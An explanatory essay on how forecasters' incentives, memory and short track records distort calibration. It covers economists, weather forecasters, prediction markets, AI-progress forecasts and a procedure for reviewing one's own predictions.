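Economists who forecast growth also have reputations at stake, but the press mostly reports on winners. *Business Week* used to print a photograph of the economist whose forecast for the previous year was most accurate, and the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* held a dinner for its winner. Reporters had little reason to embarrass whoever came last, since they wanted that person to take part again.

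Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, worked out what this would do to the forecasts. In their model, employers pay economists partly for accuracy and partly for the publicity of being exactly right, which everyone with the winning forecast has to share:

Expected pay = base − s(x − μ)² + b × P × f(x)/n(x)

Here x is the forecast, μ is the growth everyone expects on average, and f(x) is the chance that growth will be exactly x. The number of economists forecasting x is n(x), and P is the value of the publicity. The employer sets the weights on accuracy (s) and publicity (b). Economists switch forecasts until nobody can earn more by switching again.

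Suppose 100 economists agree completely about the chances in the second column. They will publish the following forecasts:

| Growth | Chance | Only accuracy pays | Only publicity pays | Both pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 1% | 20% | 0 | 20 | 16 |
| 2% | 40% | 100 | 40 | 62 |
| 3% | 20% | 0 | 20 | 16 |
| 4% | 10% | 0 | 10 | 3 |

The last column shows one particular balance between the two. When the economists are paid only for publicity, they appear to disagree widely, although they all believe the same thing. Their average forecast is unaffected, as it was for the ten forecasters competing for a single prize.

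Laster and colleagues tested this on the growth forecasts that 129 firms gave to *Blue Chip* each December over twenty years. As the model predicts, economists at banks and industrial companies, whose employers probably care most about accuracy, stayed closest to the consensus. Independent forecasters, who have the most to gain from press coverage, strayed furthest. Only one of the 38 firms with long records beat the consensus over the whole period, and the typical error of the consensus was 22% smaller than the average firm's.

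None of the four firms that beat the consensus in the first ten years did so in the next nine. Luck explains this well enough that it need not count as more evidence that success makes people overconfident. Ten of the 38 firms beat the consensus in the later years. If the earlier winners had no special skill, we would expect about one of the four to be among those ten, and there was a 28% chance that none would be.

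Independent forecasters might also depart from the consensus because they think for themselves or use unusual methods. Laster and colleagues call their evidence indirect because they could not observe what forecasters actually believed.

Owen Lamont studied the forecasts in *Business Week* and found that the longer economists had been in the profession, the further they strayed from the consensus and the less accurate they became. Lamont thinks that younger economists stay close to their colleagues to protect their reputations, while established ones have less to fear. If so, worry about looking foolish made the younger economists more accurate, because the consensus is more accurate than nearly every individual forecaster. It helped the profession as a whole less, because an economist who repeats the consensus adds no new information to it.

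In 1996, Tilman Ehrbeck and Robert Waldmann tested another way that weak forecasters might protect their reputations, which is to imitate how good forecasters revise their numbers. Readers can see those revisions long before the result is known. In forecasts of US Treasury bill rates, Ehrbeck and Waldmann found the reverse, with biases typical of forecasters who make large errors. Forecasters protecting their reputations would be unlikely to imitate bad ones, so Ehrbeck and Waldmann favoured a psychological explanation, in which forecasters are overconfident and pay too little attention to the consensus.

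Employers may influence forecasts even without a prize. In 1990, Takatoshi Ito found that exchange-rate forecasts were biased towards whatever would benefit the forecaster's industry. He could not tell whether this was wishful thinking or loyalty. Laster and colleagues found no such bias in growth forecasts, but their groups were badly suited to detecting one because most industries do better when the economy grows.

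An economist can also have a biased record for a good reason. If an overestimate of growth costs her employer twice as much as an equal underestimate, she should forecast low enough that growth exceeds her forecast two times in three. Her record will look pessimistic even though she is doing her job. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, showed that the standard tests of rationality can hardly distinguish this kind of caution from irrationality.

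Some of the biases may not exist. Eva and Winkler (2023) point out in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation* that researchers usually find a pattern in old forecast errors without checking whether it would have helped anyone predict later ones. When Eva and Winkler checked, many of the patterns in economists' forecasts did not help, though a few did, including a steady bias in forecasts of interest rates. Beshears and Milkman's study of stock analysts needs the same check, because they estimated the stubbornness and tested their correction on the same forecasts.

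### Weather forecasters

Weather forecasters are the usual example of professionals who are not overconfident. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler reported in 1977 that forecasters at the US National Weather Service were well calibrated when they gave a probability of rain. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain learns the next day whether it rained, then makes a very similar forecast. She might collect hundreds of results in a year. An analyst gets four a year for each company, and because she usually publishes a single figure without saying how sure she is, she cannot tell from the results whether she was too confident.

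Epidemiologists in the first months of COVID-19 had almost no feedback of this kind. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and colleagues asked 140 British experts, including epidemiologists, statisticians and doctors, for four predictions about the end of the year (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, 2021). For each prediction, the experts gave a range they were 75% sure would contain the answer. Only 36% to 57% of the experts gave a range that did, depending on the question. Their median forecast for deaths in Britain was 30,000, and the official count was 75,346. Members of the public did worse. All four questions concerned the same pandemic, so a single surprise could have made the experts wrong on every question, even if pride played no part.

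Feedback is one of several things that set weather forecasters apart. They also have computer models based on well-understood physics, and few of them have spent a career defending a particular prediction. But David Budescu, a psychologist who co-wrote a study of overconfident analysts, says in Fordham's *How Over Confident Are Financial Analysts* that the things that affect financial predictions affect weather predictions too.

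Commercial weather forecasts show that an audience's preferences can bias forecasts even when forecasters get enough prompt feedback to correct the bias. In 2008, J. Eric Bickel and Seong Dae Kim found that the Weather Channel, an American broadcaster, exaggerated small chances of rain. When it gave a 20% chance, it rained much less often than that. The journalist Nate Silver later reported that the company did this on purpose, because viewers resent getting wet more than they resent carrying an umbrella on a dry day.

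### Outlooks that nobody can score

Every December, banks and consultancies publish outlooks for the year ahead. Mouynes (2026), in *Scoring a decade of Wall Street and political-risk forecasts*, graded 135 of these outlooks from fifteen institutions, including Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and the International Monetary Fund. She used a public rubric, and a second researcher graded every outlook independently. Only 16% of the outlooks, or about 22, named the event that went on to move markets, and three explained how that event would affect an investor's portfolio.

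Mouynes is a former foreign minister of Panama who now runs Pixbae Advisory Strategies, a firm that advises clients on geopolitics. Some of the institutions she graded sell similar advice, so she gains if readers think less of them. The public rubric and the second grader made it harder for her to favour a particular result, but they didn't limit her choice of what to measure.

The 16% also does not measure accuracy. Someone has to decide afterwards which event moved markets, and that judgement invites hindsight bias. An outlook from December 2019 could hardly have named the pandemic. The grades cover only about ten years, and one unforeseeable event could count against more than a dozen outlooks. Neither test penalises false alarms, so an institution could improve its grade by listing fifty risks instead of ten.

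Mouynes makes a stronger case about the form of the outlooks. She complains that they have "no odds, no deadlines, no way to lose", and gives "AI is a risk" as an example. Like the "serious possibility" of a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia, this claim can't be shown to be wrong, so even an honest, self-critical author can't review it. An author who gave a 25% chance of chip shares falling by a third before July could learn from the result.

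Mouynes applies the same standard to individuals such as Jiang Xueqin, a lecturer who became famous for predicting war between the United States and Iran. He had made hundreds of other predictions, most of them wrong or still unresolved, so one success shows very little. But she then praises a statistical model for predicting all four semi-finalists of the 2026 football World Cup, which is also a single success.

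Banks also forecast the year-end level of the S&P 500 share index, and anyone can check that number, unlike a list of themes. Banks expected gains in 2022, when the index fell 19%, and were too pessimistic about 2023, when it rose 24%. Mouynes writes that these targets did worse than a coin flip, but the two years she cites are too few to establish that.

### Betting on other people's plans

In all these records, forecasters were predicting things outside their control. People also make forecasts about themselves, such as whether they will finish a thesis by Friday, which puts their self-image directly at stake. Psychologists have found that people tend to be too optimistic about their own plans (the planning fallacy) and that observers are usually more realistic.

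Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Crowds Believe in You*, tested this on Manifold, a website where users bet play money on questions that anyone can set. The current price of a bet serves as the crowd's estimate of the probability. They studied 6,150 markets in which 1,660 people had asked about their own futures, and compared them with markets about outside events:

| | Own plans | Outside events |
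|---|---|---|
| Average final price | 49.4% | 42.8% |
| How often the answer was yes | 45.0% | 41.9% |
| Overstatement, in percentage points | 4.4 | 0.9 |
| How often a market priced at 50% ended in yes | 39% | 47% |
| Movement from the opening price towards the outcome | 27.8 points | 37.3 points |
| Share of that movement from the person who set the question | 38% | 9% |

The crowd overestimated the chance that other people's plans would succeed. Part of the difference comes from the kinds of market involved, but Chen and colleagues still found a gap of 2.2 points when they compared similar markets at the same price, and 1.9 points when they compared markets set by the same people. One possible cause is that the people setting the questions could bet on their own success and push the price up.

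People betting on their own plans did push the price up a little on the first day, but they were not the main cause. The crowd overstated people's chances even in markets where the person never placed a bet, and by more than in the others. The main cause was how strangers bet. On the first day, they lowered prices for outside events by 4.5 points, which was correct because most such events don't happen. They lowered prices for people's own plans by only 0.8 points, unless the question was about something unwelcome, such as falling ill or breaking a streak. These strangers had little self-image at stake, and they earned play money for being right.

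Users may have hoped the person would succeed, or they may have taken a stated plan as evidence because they had nothing better. The unwelcome outcomes fit both explanations, because a kind stranger and a well-informed one would both bet against illness. Users who had dealt with the person before did no better than strangers, which is weak evidence against the kindness explanation.

When people set prediction market questions about themselves, they had the most pride at stake, yet their own bets accounted for 38% of the movement towards the eventual outcome. Those bets were also on the winning side 4 percentage points more often than strangers' bets in the same market. People who set questions about outside events had no such advantage. So a large personal stake does not stop people from recognising an unflattering truth about themselves and betting on it.

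But the 38% is weaker evidence of honesty than it looks. People placed nearly half of these helpful bets, measured by how far they moved the price, in the final day. A student whose thesis is due tomorrow needs little self-knowledge to admit whether it is nearly done. For bets made more than a day before the end, people's advantage over strangers was small and could have been due to chance. People also controlled the outcomes they bet on, and usually decided how the question was settled. A student who has bet on finishing may stay up all night to win, which moves the outcome towards her forecast.

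The study counts against the idea that people without a stake are better judges, since the strangers were too hopeful until the student corrected them. But it doesn't show that having a stake improves judgment, because the student, who cared most, also had the best information. To separate the effect of the stake from that of the information, a researcher would have to give strangers the same daily progress reports the student has and compare their forecasts with the student's.

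A market's prices can be accurate despite wishful betting if enough informed people bet against it. Chen and colleagues point to election markets, where prices are accurate even though many traders favour the candidate they like. The thesis market has only a handful of traders, and the student may be the only informed one. A shortage of informed traders also limits what a correction for optimism can do. When Chen and colleagues adjusted later prices for the bias they found in earlier ones, the Brier score improved by only 1.5%, too little to rule out chance. The crowd's main difficulty was telling which people would succeed.

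## What a personal track record can show, and how forecasters have reviewed theirs

People can't learn from old forecasts unless they know what those forecasts were, and memory is unreliable. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them how it had ended, then asked how likely they would have thought that ending if he had not told them. They gave higher probabilities than readers who had not been told. That year, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth also asked students to recall the probabilities they had given for various events before President Nixon visited Beijing and Moscow in 1972. When the students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had.

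### Remembering a forecast as better than it was

Meyvis, Ratner and Levav (2010), in *Why Don't We Learn to Accurately Forecast Feelings?*, tested whether such slips of memory stop people from learning. Before the 2008 US presidential election, they asked John McCain's supporters how happy they would be with the result a week later if Barack Obama won. On a nine-point scale, the supporters predicted 1.9 on average but later reported 2.7. They remembered having predicted 2.4, so they had forgotten about two-thirds of their error.

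Meyvis and colleagues think people work out what they must have predicted from how they feel now. In another of their studies, students who were listening to sombre music by Mahler remembered having expected less happiness from Obama's nomination than students who were listening to Mozart. Pride doesn't seem to be the main reason people misremember, because students in a third study misremembered their predictions even for outcomes that never happened, where they had no accuracy to defend. If Meyvis and colleagues are right, forecasters need a written record of their predictions however modest they are.

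Their last experiment tested whether seeing the original forecast helps. Fifty-three students predicted how much they would enjoy a jellybean of a middling flavour after eating their favourite flavour and after eating their least favourite. On average, they expected the order to make a difference of about 35 points. When they ate the jellybeans a month later, the difference was only 9 points. The researchers then let 22 of the students see their original predictions, on a sheet supposedly left in the folder for filing. Afterwards, all the students made the same kind of prediction about ice cream. Those who had seen the sheet expected the order to matter 32 points less than they had for jellybeans, while the others expected it to matter only 12 points less.

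The reminder therefore made people learn more from the same experience. But nobody went on to eat the ice cream, so the study doesn't show that the new predictions were more accurate. It was also small, and it concerned feelings, which are unusual things to forecast. In *Accuracy and Artifact*, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argue that people seem to overestimate their future feelings partly because they misread the question. Someone asked how happy she will be in general after a defeat may instead say how happy she will be about the defeat. This is less of a problem for the election study, where the question was about the result both times.

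The blog post *Track Records* cites research by Meyvis and colleagues as more evidence that writing down forecasts and checking them is "a huge way to improve your accuracy". The research supports keeping such a record, but it provides very little evidence of how large the benefit is.

A record also can't help someone who doesn't look at it. Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022), in *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, studied shop managers at a company with up to 300 shops, who competed for a bonus every quarter. After each quarter, the company sent every manager a full ranking, and senior managers discussed it with them. About two months after one ranking came out, the researchers offered managers $1.50 if they could recall their position to within ten places. Of the managers, 56% remembered a position that was too high and 24% one that was too low. On average, they placed themselves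 more than 30 places above their real position.

The managers at the top remembered accurately. Those in the middle could have been wrong in either direction, but they mostly remembered doing better than they had, which suggests that pride affected their memories.

The managers also bet on which fifth of the next ranking they would finish in. Huffman and colleagues compared 77 of these bets with a statistical forecast from each manager's past results, and found that 48% were too high and 21% too low. Managers with flattering memories were about 20 percentage points more likely to be overconfident. The memories may have caused the overconfidence, or confident managers may have assumed they had done well last time. Long-serving managers were about as overconfident as newer ones. Overconfident managers performed no worse than the others, so they may have had little reason to correct themselves.

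Private investors make similar mistakes. *Investor memory of past performance is positively biased and predicts overconfidence* describes studies in which investors recalled the returns on their recent trades and then looked them up. They remembered higher returns than they had achieved and forgot trades selectively. According to The Conversation's *Why are investors so cocky?*, the research covered about 900 people in three studies. A forecaster can correct her memory of an old prediction by looking it up, but she needs a complete list to find the ones she has forgotten.

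### How many forecasts it takes

Suppose that Gina looks up the 20 forecasts she made at 80% last year and finds that 13 came true. A calibrated forecaster would get 16 right on average, but bad luck would leave her with 13 or fewer about 9% of the time. The same hit rate of 65% means much more in a longer record:

| Forecasts made at 80% | Number that came true | Chance that a calibrated forecaster does this badly |
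|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13 | 9% |
| 40 | 26 | 2% |
| 100 | 65 | About 1 in 3,000 |
| 200 | 130 | Less than 1 in a million |

Gina's 20 forecasts give her a reason to suspect that she is overconfident, while 200 would give her strong evidence. Suppose that before checking, she thought she was equally likely to be calibrated or to be overconfident, with only 65% of her 80% forecasts coming true in the long run. Getting exactly 13 of 20 right is 3.4 times as likely if she is overconfident, so she should now be 77% sure that she is.

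A short record can also hide a fault. If only 65% of Gina's 80% forecasts come true in the long run, she still has a 60% chance of getting 13 or more right out of 20. Smaller faults are very hard to detect. If the true figure is 75%, she needs roughly 400 forecasts at 80% to have a four in five chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. Few people make that many forecasts in a lifetime, let alone at one level of confidence.

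A forecaster with a short record can learn more from it by pooling forecasts made at different probabilities. If she made 20 forecasts at 80% and 30 at 60%, she should expect 16 + 18 = 34 of them to come true, and she can compare that with the actual total. But pooling can also hide errors, because overconfidence at 80% and underconfidence at 60% may cancel out.

### Easy questions, missing questions and shared causes

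Gina might also have an impressive record because she chose easy questions. One remedy is to compare her Brier score with that of a simple baseline, such as always giving the event's usual frequency:

Skill = 1 − (her Brier score / the baseline's Brier score)

Suppose Gina scores 0.10 on questions about events that happen 10% of the time, and a colleague scores 0.20 on questions about events that happen half the time. Always saying 10% would have scored 0.09 on Gina's questions, and always saying 50% would have scored 0.25 on her colleague's. Relative to these baselines, Gina's skill is −11% and her colleague's is 20%, even though Gina's score looks twice as good.

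Forecasters can also count selectively without meaning to. Suppose Gina, who is perfectly calibrated, gives each of 100 events a 50% chance of happening within ten years. After five years, perhaps 25 have happened. The other 75 can't count as misses yet, because each still has five years left. If she reviews only the questions that have resolved, she will find 25 hits out of 25 and may decide that she was far too cautious. A fair review includes only questions whose deadline has passed, whether or not they resolved early.

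Misses that share a cause are a more serious problem. The table above assumes that each forecast succeeds or fails independently, as if Gina were tossing a weighted coin. If she makes 40 forecasts about house prices, mortgages and building firms, one unexpected rise in interest rates could sink most of them. Statisticians can estimate how many independent forecasts such a record is worth:

Effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

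Here N is the number of forecasts and r is the average correlation between their results. Even a correlation of 0.05, too small for Gina to notice by looking at her list, reduces 200 forecasts to the equivalent of about 18 independent ones. Her 130 hits out of 200 would then be no better evidence of overconfidence than 13 out of 20. She can still learn from the misses, but what she learns may be about interest rates rather than her own overconfidence.

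### Whether good forecasters stay good

Even a fairly short record can help predict who will forecast well next. In a 2021 paper, Mark Himmelstein, Pavel Atanasov and David Budescu used people's results on the questions that closed first to predict their accuracy on later ones. The data came from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, the later US government tournament, which had 326 reasonably active volunteers in its first season and 547 paid participants in its second.

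The researchers scored past accuracy in three ways. The table shows how much of the later difference between forecasters they could account for, once they had also included people's test scores, background and level of activity:

| How they scored past accuracy | Volunteers, after 80 questions | Paid forecasters, after 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with other people on the same questions | 34% | 41% |
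| Also allowing for how far ahead each forecast was | 41% | 48% |
| Also giving more weight to questions that separate good forecasters from bad | 57% | 53% |

Test scores and background alone accounted for only 14% of the differences in forecasters' accuracy in the first season and 11% in the second. Once about 20 questions had closed, past performance predicted later accuracy better, though this partly reflected effort. Among the volunteers, the number of forecasts a person had made was a better predictor than past accuracy until about 40 questions had closed.

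These results are consistent with Gina needing hundreds of forecasts, because she is asking a harder question. When many people answer the same questions, they all face the same surprises, so much of the luck cancels out when they are compared. Gina wants to know whether events she gives an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time, and she can't learn that from other people's forecasts.

Skill was also easier to detect among the volunteers because they differed so much in ability and effort. The professional economists described earlier were more alike, and the early winners among them did not keep winning. When forecasters are all competent and have the same data, a good record depends more on luck.

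### Taking a record to a new subject

The competition's questions were all of a similar kind, so a forecaster's record might not help on a different subject. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts entered a tournament about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, published in 2025, covers the 38 questions, out of 172, that had closed by then. Four concerned AI, and the table shows what chance each group had given to what actually happened:

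| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test covering many school and university subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters did worse than the experts on all four. On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, but the superforecasters were closer. They expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million.

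The superforecasters had expected less change than the experts in both carbon capture and AI, which made their forecasts more accurate on carbon capture and less accurate on AI. Expecting little change usually works well in world politics, where most governments survive the year and most treaties don't get signed by the deadline. But a forecaster who earned an excellent record that way can do worse when she moves to a subject that changes faster.

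Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters were about as accurate as the specialists, which is a respectable result. Both groups were far more accurate than educated members of the public, but individuals in both failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". General progress in AI drove all four AI results, so they are closer to one large miss than to four separate ones.

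In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found the same pattern in forecasts for the following 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. The leaders' forecasts were the most accurate, even though they had the most money and reputation at stake in fast progress. But they also knew the most about their own products, and people who always predict fast progress will look accurate whenever progress is fast.

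A good short-term record is even less useful for settling arguments about the distant future. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no relation to how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100.

### Forecasters who graded themselves

Todd also reviewed his own forecasts. In a March 2025 article, he argued that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) by 2030. By his count, about three of the article's estimates for the end of 2026 were on track, and three or four predicted progress that was too slow. In August 2025, he joined a forecasting panel and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. AI had reached 94% by September 2026. He also gave AI a 7% chance of solving a problem as famous as the Millennium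 Prize problems by the end of 2027, and he writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

Todd traced his underestimates of AI progress to two mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often guessed halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. He also misjudged what steady progress looks like in test scores. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in a year, someone who expects it to keep gaining two points a year will predict 12% four years later, but it will reach 64% if it keeps doubling.

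The second was a mistake in reasoning regardless of the outcome, but the first may only have been bad luck. Todd says it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last, and a guess halfway between the two trends was sensible if both were equally likely. A forecaster who treats every such guess as an error will learn to favor whichever trend held last time.

Todd reports that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate after that. Reviewing his track record may explain the improvement. But both corrections raised his forecasts, and AI kept advancing quickly, so raising them for any reason would probably have made them more accurate.

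The date of Todd's review also affected which errors he could find. If AI passes 32% in the spring, a forecast of 32% for December is already too low, but a forecast that is too high can't be proven wrong until December. His most optimistic forecast, that the leading AI companies would reach $225 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026, was still unresolved when he wrote.

Todd's conclusion also wasn't especially painful for him. Critics had accused him of believing company hype in the 2025 article, and he answered them by admitting that he had been too cautious. That doesn't make the admission wrong, but publishing an error that helps one's opponents is a better test of self-criticism.

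"AI 2027", a scenario published in April 2025, described AI taking over programming and then reaching superintelligence by the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by members of the same team, estimated that AI had advanced at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Treating all 15 numerical predictions equally would have given 75%, or even 84%, but the team averaged by category because seven of the 15 were about computing power. Their choice made them look worse, but it shows how much freedom forecasters have when they grade themselves.

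They also disclosed an error in a graph they had published. AI's ability to complete long programming tasks was advancing at 66% of the pace shown in the graph, but at 104% of the pace in their corrected model. A reader who saw only the 104% would think the original forecast had been almost perfect.

When the AI Futures Project repeated the exercise in August 2026, the estimate rose to between 70% and 90%. Some of the rise may come from changes in method, because the forecasters had dropped some older predictions, including one about SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. In the scenario, AI's score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. Leaving out a result like that can raise the average even if progress has not sped up. The forecasters' worst miss was on how much the public cares about AI, and they wondered whether they had picked a poor measure.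 They may be right, but the experts Tetlock studied also criticized the test after failing it.

The miss on SWE-bench Verified probably had little to do with pride in the scenario. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey whose respondents had no scenario to defend. According to the AI Futures Project, they expected a best score of 88% by the end of 2025, and the actual best was 81%. The same people underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half, but their benchmark forecast was too high, so even in this period forecasters did not underestimate everything.

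The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, grades its own predictions every year. It has published grades for 69 of them from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That means 48% were full hits. Nobody can tell whether 48% is good, because the predictions had no probabilities. It would be excellent for long shots but poor for near-certainties.

For several years from 2014, Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, published a list of predictions with probabilities and later reported how many had come true at each level of confidence. This format can reveal overconfidence, but only when several years are combined. A hundred predictions spread over six levels leave about 17 at each, so one year's results are mostly noise. Some of his predictions were also about his own life, where he could influence the outcome.

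Another approach is to have someone or something else do the grading. In *AI predictions 2025 report card*, Taylor-Watt asked three AI assistants to grade the predictions, having graded the previous year's personally. ChatGPT gave 8 out of 10 to a prediction that Google would consolidate its lead in AI video and lead in building virtual worlds. This keeps the forecaster's pride out of the grading, but the forecaster still chose the wording, and "consolidate" leaves a lot of room for opinion.

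### Grading someone else

An outsider has no need to protect the forecaster's self-image. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu, a former Google engineer, graded the predictions of a well-known critic of the AI industry. Luu began by disclosing possible biases, including small investments in start-ups and a failed interview at an AI company.

Luu's main example is a talk from November 2024 in which Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and argued that big technology firms were pushing AI because they no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue rose 22% in 2025 and another 30% in the first half of 2026. Luu admits that someone could still say Meta is dying but hasn't died yet. Zitron gave no deadline, so a defender can always say that only the timing was wrong.

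For this reason, Luu also examined Zitron's argument. Zitron had relied on an outside company's estimate that Facebook was losing users. Luu thinks such estimates are too rough to show a decline, and points out that Meta's own figures show no lasting one. Examining the argument is useful because it doesn't depend on how events turned out. As Luu says, someone could have the same record as Zitron with reasonable arguments, or be right every time for bad reasons.

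Outside graders have stakes of their own. Luu has criticised other people's predictions before, and readers enjoy seeing a confident pundit proved wrong. Luu also suspects that Zitron relies on readers not to think about his numbers, a guess about motive that a list of predictions can't confirm. And outsiders can't see how a forecaster arrived at a number. Todd knew he had guessed halfway between two trends, but a stranger would have seen only that his number was too low.

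Graders can limit their own discretion by stating in advance what would change their verdicts. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027. It rates three major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. It also lists the evidence that would change each verdict, so readers can object if that evidence appears and the grader doesn't change the verdict.

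### Why improvement after a review proves little

Even if all these forecasters did better after their reviews, luck could explain the improvement. Suppose Gina is perfectly calibrated and averages 16 hits out of 20 forecasts a year, but reviews her forecasts only after a bad year, such as one with 13 hits. She should expect 16 hits the next year whether or not she does a review, but if she gets them, she will credit the review.

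Forecasters also gain experience and read more about their subject, and their questions change from year to year. Forecasting for a given date gets easier as that date approaches. Himmelstein and colleagues found that accuracy improved steadily as questions neared their closing dates. Published reviews are also a selected group, since people with embarrassing records can choose not to publish them.

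The reviews are still worth reading as case reports, the way doctors read about single patients. Todd's is good evidence that a forecaster can identify a specific mistake and describe it clearly enough for others to avoid it. One person's history can't show whether he would have stopped making that mistake anyway.

### A review procedure

Gina could start her review by writing down each probability with a deadline, a rule for deciding the answer, and her reasons. She should also note how likely the event would be if her main assumption were wrong, so that she can't adjust that estimate later. The evidence for keeping the original number is good. Studies of hindsight bias show that people misremember it, and the jellybean experiment suggests that they learn more when they see it. The evidence for recording reasons is less direct. Koriat's volunteers became better calibrated when they listed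 reasons on both sides, but none of them went back to the lists later.

When the deadlines have passed, she should score the whole list against a baseline, such as no change, the recent trend or a prediction market's price. This gives her a truer picture of her skill. Simple rules have matched or beaten individual forecasters often enough to make the comparison a serious test, and Himmelstein and colleagues predicted future accuracy better when they allowed for each question's difficulty and timing. Laboratory experiments suggest that detailed feedback on calibration helps people more than learning the outcomes alone.

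Next, she could pick ten forecasts at random from both her hits and her misses, and reread her reasons before looking up what happened. If she examines only her misses, she will find fault with sound reasoning that was unlucky and overlook bad reasoning that happened to work. Two findings from earlier sections suggest that hits need review too. Tetlock's hedgehogs learned much more readily from hits than from misses, and stock analysts became bolder and less accurate after a run of good forecasts. For each hit, she can explain how the opposite might have happened, an exercise that reduced hindsight bias in Fischhoff's experiments. This evidence is all indirect, and the tournament's data on post-mortems are too confounded to add to it.

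Finally, she should test any correction on new questions, because a correction based on past errors may not improve later forecasts. If she decides her 80% forecasts should have been 65%, she can record both numbers for a while and score them separately. When Eva and Winkler checked patterns in economists' past errors, many did not help predict later errors. People who learn to lower their confidence on hard questions can also become underconfident on easy ones.

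She would need about 160 new questions to test the correction. If 65% is the right figure, the correction improves her expected Brier score by 0.0225 per question, but luck makes the difference on any single question much larger. Over 160 questions, the expected gain would be about twice the typical error from chance. She would need more questions if their outcomes shared a cause. Some mistakes can be found sooner. Todd could have checked with a calculator that adding two points a year is different from doubling, even if all his forecasts had come true.
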